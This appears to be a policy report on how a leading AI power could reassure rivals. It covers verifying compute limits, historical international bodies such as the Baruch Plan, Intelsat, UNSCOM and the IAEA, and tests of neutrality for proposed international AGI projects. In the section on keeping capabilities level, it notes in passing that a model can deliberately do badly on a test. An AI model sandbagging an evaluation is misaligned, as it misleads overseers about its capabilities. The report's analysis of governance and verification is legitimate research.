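A rival therefore has to establish that the systems it knows about obey the limits and that no powerful secret systems exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides each of these checks into two tasks. For declared computing, inspectors check that the leader's reports are accurate and that the reported activities follow the rules. For undeclared computing, they look for hidden uses of known data centres and for hidden data centres.

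A cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports but only 40% of hidden data centres, a dishonest leader would build a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend covering every task with several independent methods, and identify six:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
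- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering.

Three methods that each had a 40% chance of finding a hidden site would together have a 78% chance if their failures were independent. Some methods would work better or worse depending on who led. For example, an American engineer who reported a violation could turn to courts and newspapers for protection, while a Chinese engineer would have much less to rely on.

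Secret systems are the harder problem, because a country can prove it has a system by showing it but can't prove this way that it has no others. Counting advanced chips helps. If inspectors knew how many existed and could account for 97% of them, a secret project could have at most 3%, unless there was also a secret chip factory.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of detection and enforcement methods, puts the size of hidden site that outsiders could detect at the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It acknowledges that only one study supports this figure and that researchers have barely investigated deliberate concealment. Even a site of that size could seriously undermine a strict agreement.

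*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with monitoring of those above 10²². If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about three days, and 1,000 would take about a month.

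### Inspection can expose secrets and targets

An inspector who can confirm what a model does may also learn how to copy it, and a complete list of data centres tells an enemy where to aim. The leader would be giving this information to the country most likely to use it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to protect the secrets:

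1. Both countries inspect the software that will run the tests.
2. The leader's hardware makes a short digital fingerprint of each computation, which reveals nothing about its content.
3. The leader later brings the model and its data to a neutral data centre that both countries guard.
4. The fingerprints confirm that the leader has not substituted a different model or different data.
5. The rival's tests run inside the data centre, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

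The rival can keep its test questions secret too, so the leader cannot train a model just to pass them.

Parts of this already work. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have run private tests on private data using confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden while software processes it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks this is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from American or Chinese hackers. Human inspectors could settle unclear cases, but they would remember any secrets they saw. Harack and colleagues mention that inspectors might have to live in isolation for years, but think this would usually be unworkable.

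If American chips contained verification features, China could not be sure that they reported only what the two countries had agreed, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

As for targets, Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both also had missiles on submarines that the other could not easily find, whereas data centres are large and hard to protect.

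Inspection could even make an attack more likely. It would lower q, the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse, but might raise s, the chance that an attack would work. Suppose it cut q from 0.6 to 0.3 and raised s from 0.5 to 0.8. With the other values from the middle row of the threshold table, the attack threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.21. The rival would still attack, because q would still be above the threshold.

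Harack and colleagues suggest putting some data centres in containers, with monitoring equipment inside, and letting the leader move them to undisclosed places. This would protect the data centres from missiles. But a leader allowed to hide approved data centres could more easily hide a forbidden one, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on their count of the chips.

### What is ready and what needs years

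Harack and colleagues believe that countries could verify rules for computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They believe this even though they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less hopeful, mainly because it says treaty verification depends on technology that is still in early research, including new features inside chips. Harack and colleagues rely more on devices outside the chip, which manufacturers could make with older technology and add to existing data centres.

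| Method or rule | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Need little preparation, but may not catch much | Baker and colleagues |
| Confidential computing | Usable now for commercial models | Harack |
| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps only several months to build and install | Harack and colleagues |
| New features inside chips | Six to eight years or more until widespread | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
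| Rules for data-centre computing | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited today, and still limited after five years | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months covers only the devices. Baker and colleagues think cheaters could get around both the devices and the chip features until researchers make substantial progress. The last row is a problem for active shields, because a rival would have to verify the inner workings of the leader's weapons.

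Under the 1987 treaty on land-based missiles, nuclear inspectors could use radiation detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful system before it did harm.

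Export controls could provide some practice in checking limits on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a test in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than about 100 kilometres away. Such tests would help the United States find chips smuggled into China, but they would not reassure China unless the United States accepted similar checks on its own chips.

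### Keeping capabilities level

The leader could avoid some of these problems by not getting far ahead. A rival with nearly equal AI could defend itself, so it would depend less on the leader's good intentions. Patell and Guest cite work by Onni Aarne and James Petrie on using FlexHEGs to preserve a balance of power if one country would otherwise pull far ahead.

The two countries could compare test results to see whether their models were equally capable. But the leader would have to prove that it had no better model in reserve, and a model can deliberately do badly on a test.

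When rivals have equal computing power, there is also less time to react to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a two-country agreement to pause AI development. In the model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because at first about 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and inspectors would have to monitor about 2.7 times as intensively to deter it from cheating.

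The time the follower would need to catch up also shrinks as both countries install more chips during the pause. In the main example, it falls from 12 months to 5.74 after two years. Gan calculates that the agreement would stop being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. Halving that cost would extend this period to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would prevent an agreement. The scenario is invented, but it shows why countries would need to build verification tools before a pause rather than during one.

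A balance between two countries also does little to make other countries safer. India would be no safer if the United States and China were evenly matched, unless each was willing to protect it from the other.

### Sharing access and profits

The leader could keep its lead but let other countries use its AI. Baker and colleagues distinguish a promise to share a particular model from a promise to share the best one. Users could verify the first promise by checking that their answers came from the promised model. Verifying the second again requires proof that the developer has no better model.

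The leader can cut off a rival's access in a crisis if the model stays on the leader's computers. Once the leader hands over the model itself, it cannot take the model back and has to worry about how the rival will use it. Harack and colleagues expect this worry to keep limiting such transfers even if verification improves.

Profit-sharing is much easier to check, because a government knows whether a payment has arrived. Payments could do a lot to reassure a country that fears losing its industries or having to accept worse terms of trade. They would be much less reassuring to a country that fears for its survival, since a leader that overthrew its government could also stop paying.

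In the bottom row of the threshold table, a rival that expected to lose 20 from hard bargaining would attack even if it feared nothing worse. A share of the profits worth 20 would remove that reason to attack. But if the rival also saw a 30% chance that the leader would trample it, a loss of 100, an attack would still be worth 21.6, about twice what the rival would lose by attacking. The profit share would prevent an attack only if the rival put the chance of being trampled below about 14%.

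Large early payments from the leader might help indirectly, because the rival could spend them on missiles or its own AI. That spending would reduce the leader's advantage, which might reassure the rival more than the money itself.

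## International bodies that rivals trusted or rejected

Instead of limiting its own AI, a leader could hand control of it to an international organisation. This would reassure rivals only if they believed that no single state controlled the organisation or could take it over. Governments have proposed or created international bodies for atomic energy, satellites and weapons inspections. States that distrusted these bodies wanted to know who had the votes, whom the staff really worked for, who would keep the technology until the handover and who could punish violations.

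### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations created a 12-member commission to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. In June the US delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. Under *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to know more about atomic energy than any country did, so that it could recognise misuse.

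An earlier American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, relied mainly on early warning. Only the authority would be allowed to run dangerous plants, so any other such plant would be a sign of cheating. Baruch kept this idea but added the threat of sanctions, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He also wanted to bar the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishments for atomic violations. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate.

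Baruch's speech gave no voting rule for the authority itself. The authority would choose its staff for their competence and, as far as possible, from many countries, though in 1946 most people who knew how to make a bomb had worked on the American project.

The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working and penalties were in place, and it would reveal its secrets in stages. Baruch set no dates for these steps. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

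#### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

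An example with invented numbers shows why the order mattered. Suppose the Soviet Union gets 0 if it refuses Baruch's plan and builds its own bomb. It gets 10 if it accepts and everyone disarms, but loses 20 if it accepts and the United States then keeps its bombs. It should accept only if it thinks the chance that the United States will disarm is above two in three. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to take a similar gamble on Soviet honesty.

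Smaller steps could have made this easier. If the two sides had taken turns, so that the Soviet Union lost only 4 in a breakdown, it would have needed only a 29% chance that the United States would disarm. But the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, so hiding one or two would have preserved much of its advantage. American scientists would also still have known how to make more.

#### The December vote

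Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet view, explains that the new system would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the plan was a way of preserving the American atomic monopoly.

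The Soviet position then shifted slightly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection, but the inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

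The commission voted on 31 December. Ten members supported Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Soviet officials also feared majority rule because, as the vote showed, they could count on only one of the other eleven members. They could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it was effectively dead.

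#### Whether Stalin would have refused any plan

Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already ten months old when Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. If so, the Soviet complaints about voting and timing were partly excuses.

But Gromyko added that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American bombs either. Truman first wanted a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own bomb, and his government wanted to keep a deterrent because it was sending its soldiers home while large Soviet forces remained in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough to produce it. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and their distrust of each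 other had grown since early 1945. By mid-1946, the American government had also lost whatever hope it had for international control.

Stalin would probably have refused any plan that the United States could have accepted. Nobody offered him a plan in which the United States disarmed first and the Soviet Union kept its veto over punishment, so we cannot know whether he would have accepted it. His reasons for wanting a bomb also went beyond his opinion of the United States, and he would probably have wanted one even if only Britain had had one.

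### Intelsat and Intersputnik

The Soviet Union also stayed out of the international body for satellite communications, though these were much less dangerous than atomic bombs. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat to run a worldwide satellite system. The United States had kept the negotiations out of the UN, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and that poorer countries would want one vote each.

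According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat members' votes depended on their estimated use of the system, based on telephone traffic. Domestic long-distance calls counted, including those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. This share would fall as more countries joined, but never below 50.5%.

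The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone and block anything it disliked. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least one European member. On some of these, including budgets and contracts, 8.5% was enough if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then overrule all of Europe. In practice, members decided most things unanimously.

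Intelsat's manager was COMSAT, a private American company that Congress had set up in 1962. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Intelsat had few ways to punish a member, but the American government controlled the rockets members needed. In the early 1970s, that government offered to launch the Franco-German satellite Symphonie only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments then put more effort into building their own rocket, Ariane.

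Soviet officials objected that Intelsat's practice of weighting votes by use put the United States in charge. In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight allies founded Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote. But Intersputnik had its headquarters in Moscow and used Soviet satellites, so its smaller members depended on the Soviet Union however they voted. It remained tiny compared with Intelsat.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat partly because of American control and partly because most of its long-distance communications were domestic, so it had less to gain from a worldwide system. It was willing to use Intelsat when it did not have to rely on it. In 1971 the two governments agreed to improve the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow by sending messages over both an Intelsat link and a Soviet satellite link. Neither country could then cut the line by switching off its own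 system.

#### The reforms of the 1970s

The founders had promised to renegotiate Intelsat's rules later, and the new ones took effect in 1973. They reduced American control in several ways:

- The American share of the votes could no longer exceed 40%, however much the United States used the system.
- Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979.
- A new assembly gave each country one vote, though votes weighted by use remained in another of Intelsat's governing bodies.
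- Members got a procedure for setting up separate systems, which the earlier rules had not allowed.

The United States expected its technological lead to shrink, and accepted less control later in return for a quick agreement on favourable terms. This fits Ikenberry's account of why a leader accepts limits. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, partly for this reason.

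The reforms satisfied American allies, who had already joined, but the Soviet Union kept its own system. It might have been easier to persuade in 1964, before it founded a rival organisation. If a leader shares control only after its advantage has faded, its rivals may no longer need what it offers.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find and remove Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had no vote in it. The commission's chairman reported to the Council, where the United States could veto any attempt to lift the sanctions on Iraq. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and kept paying them.

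Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) needed intelligence. The United States had the best, and it lent them spy planes and listening equipment. *UNSCOM* (Jacobs 1999), a paper by a former chief inspector, called the commission "a United Nations intelligence organization". The methods that could find a hidden missile could also help the United States find Saddam Hussein.

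In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Iraq. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the inspectors' work. The officials denied using UNSCOM to try to overthrow Saddam.

A more damaging report in March revealed that American technicians who installed UNSCOM's monitoring equipment had hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi military commanders. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that they did this without UNSCOM's knowledge and that the information had nothing to do with its mission. A neutral chairman and honest inspectors would not have prevented this, because the chairman did not know about the antennas.

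Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, made wider accusations. In an article by Vest and Madsen (1999), he said that the United States controlled one eavesdropping operation but insisted that a foreigner with a security clearance operate the equipment. He said the British withdrew their staff after the Americans refused to explain how they would use the data. Ritter also claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a 1996 coup attempt that they might have organised, but CBS News reported that he did not prove all his claims.

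Iraq had long called the UNSCOM inspectors spies and obstructed them. It would probably have obstructed them even without any spying, because it wanted to keep some of its weapons secret. In December 1998 the inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days without a new Security Council vote, and Iraq refused to let the inspectors back. The reports of spying came out afterwards, so they did not end the inspections, but they made it much harder for other countries to defend UNSCOM. The Arms Control Association thought at the time that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility.

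In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than for their own governments. Iraq kept it out until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The inspectors found no active weapons programmes and asked for more time, but the United States invaded in March 2003. Having the UN employ the inspectors had reduced the risk of spying but gave them no control over whether the United States went to war.

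### Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a much wider membership than Intelsat and is more independent than UNSCOM was. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped write its rules in the 1950s. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), the United States drafted them with seven other countries before asking for Soviet comments in 1955. A group of 12 countries, including the Soviet Union, then agreed on a 23-member Board of Governors.

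Poorer countries worried that those with advanced nuclear industries would dominate the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors. India's delegate warned that this could create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. The Board now has 35 members. Countries adopted a further expansion in 1999, but it had still not come into force in 2026.

The IAEA's statute reserves some Board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and all the members elect the rest. Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions. The staff may not take instructions from any government. The Board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

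The Soviet Union could accept these terms because the IAEA let it keep its bombs and its veto. It had nuclear weapons by 1957, and it later shared the American interest in stopping other countries from building them. The states that submitted to the strictest inspections, such as Iran, had no nuclear weapons.

#### The dispute since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear material. According to UN Geneva (2025), 19 members voted for the resolution, three voted against and 11 abstained. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it and that Iran called it "political".

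Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. It complained that the agency had not condemned the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran later agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but cancelled the agreement after the IAEA Board passed another critical resolution that November (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

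A new war began on 28 February 2026 and further damaged nuclear sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September, the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution while American forces were still fighting Iran, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). This time, 23 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight members abstained.

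Iran, Russia and China said the IAEA's decision to report Iran to the UN Security Council had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China could also veto any new sanctions. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the attacks on the nuclear sites had made safe access impossible. But the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out, according to a joint Western statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

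By November, the only place the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power plant. *Iran's Vienna mission slams Grossi's 'selective outrage' over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported that Iranian diplomats accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of a double standard in his response to such attacks. Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) reported that in late November the nuclear chief ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes.

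#### Was the agency biased?

Iran had its own reasons to attack the agency's reputation. Inspectors had found unexplained traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had not said what happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. A government hiding a weapons programme would accuse even fair inspectors of bias.

The voting also does not suggest that the Western powers controlled the Board. They needed support from other regions to reach 23 votes, and in June 2025 nearly a third of the members abstained. Support grew after the strikes, though the Board's membership had partly changed by then.

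Iran had a better case about how its enemies used the agency's findings. The country that was bombing Iran could propose resolutions against it, and an Israeli attack had followed one of those resolutions by a day. The resolution may have made the attack easier to justify, though it did not cause it, since Israel must have planned the attack long before the vote. Grossi said in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he had no way to prevent such attacks.

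### What the distrustful states objected to

Each of these bodies had international members, but the state that distrusted it still did not consider it neutral. The table includes the Soviet decision to join the IAEA for comparison.

| Body | Distrustful state | Votes it could count on | Whether a veto protected it | Its response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's authority, 1946 | Soviet Union | 2 of 12 on the UN commission | No, Baruch wanted to remove it | Refused and built a bomb |
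| Intelsat, 1964 | Soviet Union | None, since it was not a member | No, and the United States had a majority | Founded Intersputnik |
| UNSCOM, 1991 | Iraq | None | Not against existing sanctions or American bombing | Obstructed inspectors, then kept them out |
| IAEA, 1957 | Soviet Union | Its own and its allies' on the Board | Yes, its own in the Security Council | Joined |
| IAEA, 2025–26 | Iran | 3 of 35 on the main resolutions | Against new sanctions, but not against attacks | Stopped most inspections |

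Giving every country one vote would not have satisfied the Soviet Union in 1946, because most UN members were politically closer to the United States. By the 1970s many former colonies had joined the UN, and the United States often lost votes in the General Assembly. A voting rule that looks neutral may therefore favour whichever country has more support among the members at the time.

The argument over who should act first has continued since 1946. The Western powers want Iran to admit inspectors now, while Iran's president says his country will accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Each side wants to keep its main source of pressure until the other has acted.

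Punishing violations was the hardest problem, because the international bodies had no forces of their own. Iraq and Iran could both see that the inspectors might report honestly and the United States might attack anyway. Baruch's authority would have had the same weakness. Until the United States gave up its bombs, it could have answered a Soviet violation with an atomic attack, and nobody could have threatened it in the same way.

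American involvement increased rivals' suspicion in every case but did not determine the outcome by itself. The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for an atomic agency in 1946 but joined the IAEA, which the United States had also proposed, in 1957. By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb and Stalin was dead. Iran accepted unusually intrusive IAEA inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal and began to restrict them only after the United States had left the deal. The agency's membership and voting rules had changed little by 2025, when Iran suspended cooperation, but by then Iran had lost most of the deal's benefits and had been attacked.

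## Designing an international AI project that a rival would accept

Most proposals for sharing control of advanced AI would have several countries or their investors build it together. Others would have governments jointly stop anyone from building it. A rival's reaction would depend on details that determine whether one member could take over the project, such as who could switch off the data centres.

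### The main proposals

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill, contains the most detailed plan, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI". The Five Eyes countries would found the project with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. These nine would pay one or more companies to build AGI and later superintelligence, and members would need the project's approval to train frontier models outside it. The United States would make most decisions alone, but the other founders would have a say in a few important ones, such as how the AI should behave and when to release it. MacAskill describes the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

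Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would rather build on existing companies, partly because a treaty could take too long. People and governments anywhere, including America's rivals, could buy shares in the leading AI company or companies. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate these companies but promise not to nationalise them. Foreign shareholders would get part of the profits and some votes, and influential investors in many countries would have a personal reason to defend the arrangement.

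Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes starting with European states and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It calls for €35 billion over three years so that the laboratory can afford competitive computing power.

Scher and colleagues propose a halt in which nobody would lead. The United States and China would stop their own progress towards superintelligence and make everyone else stop too, until researchers had solved the main safety problems.

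| | Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | Open global investment (Bostrom) | CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | Halt (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine democracies, then others that buy in | Anyone who can buy shares | European states and close partners | The United States and China, then as many states as possible |
| Votes | 52% for the United States, with a two-thirds rule for major decisions | By share, with more votes for some shares than others | Member states have the final say | A council of the United States and China, which could add members |
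| Data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Mainly in the host country, with some abroad | The laboratory's own computing | Under inspection wherever they are |
| Model weights | Each founder holds an encrypted part | The company holds them, perhaps partly abroad | Open where safe, secret where necessary | No new frontier models |
| Outsiders | Benefits if they stop frontier training, exclusion from AI trade if they don't | Can invest, and can regulate the company's products at home | May join later, with different levels of access | Face chip controls and sanctions, then disruption of their projects |

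### Five tests of neutrality

A rival that feared the United States would want to know how it could turn an international project into an American one. It might give orders to the AI or its operators, cut off the other members, copy the model and run it at home, rewrite the rules, or send soldiers into the data centres. For a project to be credibly neutral, no single state can:

1. command the systems
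2. cut off other countries' access to them
3. copy the model weights
4. change the rules
5. seize the site.

A state needs only one of these methods to work, so good protection against four of them does not make up for weakness against the fifth. If a rival gave each method an independent 7% chance of success, it would see a 30% chance that at least one would work.

MacAskill's draft treaty would stop the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. But an American majority would direct the project's daily work, and an American company would probably carry it out. The US government could pressure that company, as the Pentagon did when it threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate. The company in Bostrom's proposal would also have to obey American law. He adds that if AI improved very quickly, effective oversight might require officials to work unusually closely with the company, which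 would make the company look less independent.

The United States has already cut off foreign users once. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *License to Model* (2026), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. No government had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. DW reported that the order could have kept Anthropic's staff in Canada and Britain from using the models. The government lifted it on 30 June, after Anthropic promised closer cooperation, but said it could reimpose the restrictions, according to DW.

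A foreign shareholder in Bostrom's company would have kept its shares during those weeks but could not have used the AI. Canada and Britain would be founders of MacAskill's project, but a similar order could still cut them off unless the treaty overrode American export law. An international laboratory that rented its computing power from American companies would face the same risk. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that a CERN-like body for AI safety research would need its own technical infrastructure.

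To prevent copying, MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, at least six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. He is not sure that this is technically feasible. The data centres would still need to use the weights to run the model, and half of them would be on American soil. The protection would therefore depend on hardware that could keep the weights secret from the host country.

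The voting rules protect the other founders less than they first appear to. The United States would get 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. MacAskill reserves 10% for all countries in good standing and would sell the remaining 23%, partly to companies, which would not get votes. If companies bought all of that 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. It alone would then have the two-thirds majority needed for major decisions, including changes to the treaty. The other founders' only protection would be a rule that six of the nine founders must agree, which MacAskill includes in his summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty.

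Shareholders in Bostrom's proposed company could have even less influence. He suggests letting any one country own up to perhaps 20% of the company, but some shares might carry 1,000 times as many votes as others. Suppose the company issued 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each and a million special shares with 1,000 votes each. If China bought 20% of all the shares, but only ordinary ones, it would have less than 2% of the votes.

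Bostrom and MacAskill would both use remote switches to discourage anyone from seizing the data centres. In Bostrom's example, several countries hold digital keys, and the data centres run only while enough of them keep sending signed messages. With nine keys and a minimum of six messages, any four countries could stop the project. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding country access to the switches. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* goes further, proposing that every participating country hold significant means to halt dangerous AI development anywhere in the world.

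Giving more governments a switch that can shut down the project makes seizing it less attractive but a shutdown more likely. If any one of nine governments could stop the project, and each independently had a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a shutdown would be 37% a year. If stopping it took four of them, the chance would fall below 0.1%, but a rival that wanted to stop the project would then have to persuade three other governments. The switches would be useless if the United States could disable them or had already copied the weights.

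CERN comes closer to passing the tests. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* attributes CERN's success partly to its treaty, its public funding and its independence from any single country. However, particle physics has little military value, so no member has much reason to seize the laboratory. CERN's members can also jointly exclude a state, as they did in 2024 when CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine.

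### How much fear an international body would remove

Suppose China thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the United States would abuse a decisive advantage if it led openly. If an international body led instead, China might put the chance that the United States would capture it at 0.3. It might add 0.05 for the chance that the body would abuse its power without any help from Washington. China's belief in abuse would then be:

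0.3 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.17

This is less than half of 0.4. In the middle row of the earlier threshold table, where the attack threshold is 0.33, China would attack an American project but not the international one. In the bottom row, where China thinks the advantage is very likely and an attack would probably work, the threshold is 0.14, so China would attack both.

To get below 0.14, the body would have to reduce the chance of American capture to about 0.22. If the five methods of capture were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of each would have to be slightly less than 5%. Even a very good voting system would therefore achieve little if China thought there was a 25% chance that American troops would seize the data centres.

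An international project might also be less dangerous to attack than an American one, because it would have no nuclear weapons of its own. If that lowered the threshold in the middle row to 0.10, China would attack the international project there too. An American promise to defend the project would discourage an attack, but it might also make American capture of the project look more likely.

### How a coalition of democracies looks to China

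MacAskill wants democracies to run the project partly because its power could be enormous. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improved quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. If several democracies controlled it, the others could resist one that became authoritarian. The note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

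The founders might see their coalition as protection against tyranny, but the Chinese government would probably see it as an American alliance, because all the other founders are US allies or close military partners. Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. MacAskill suggests getting suppliers to promise not to serve countries that are not in good standing, and names China and Russia as possible examples.

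To be in good standing, China would have to stop training frontier models without the project's permission. In return it would get cheap but limited access to the AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate its sovereignty. If every country qualified, China's free shares would be just under 1% of the total. It could buy more, but the United States would still have enough votes to block any major decision, including one to restore China's good standing. China would be giving up independent frontier training, its best protection, in exchange for a promise from the countries it feared.

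MacAskill accepts that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict, and he would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. *AGI and World Government* likewise warns that excluded countries might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or attack. Forethought therefore wants these countries to receive major benefits and credible reassurances, though it is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

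The five tests do not solve this problem, because they only restrain individual states. Nine allies could run a project that none of them could capture alone and still use it together against China.

China presents its own AI body as more open than Western-led ones. Those tend to ask members to share certain political values, while the proposed design of the Chinese body asked only that they be sovereign states, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, invited every country to join the Chinese body while the G7 countries were meeting in France without China. But the members of a body that any country can join may still depend on its host, as the smaller members of Intersputnik did.

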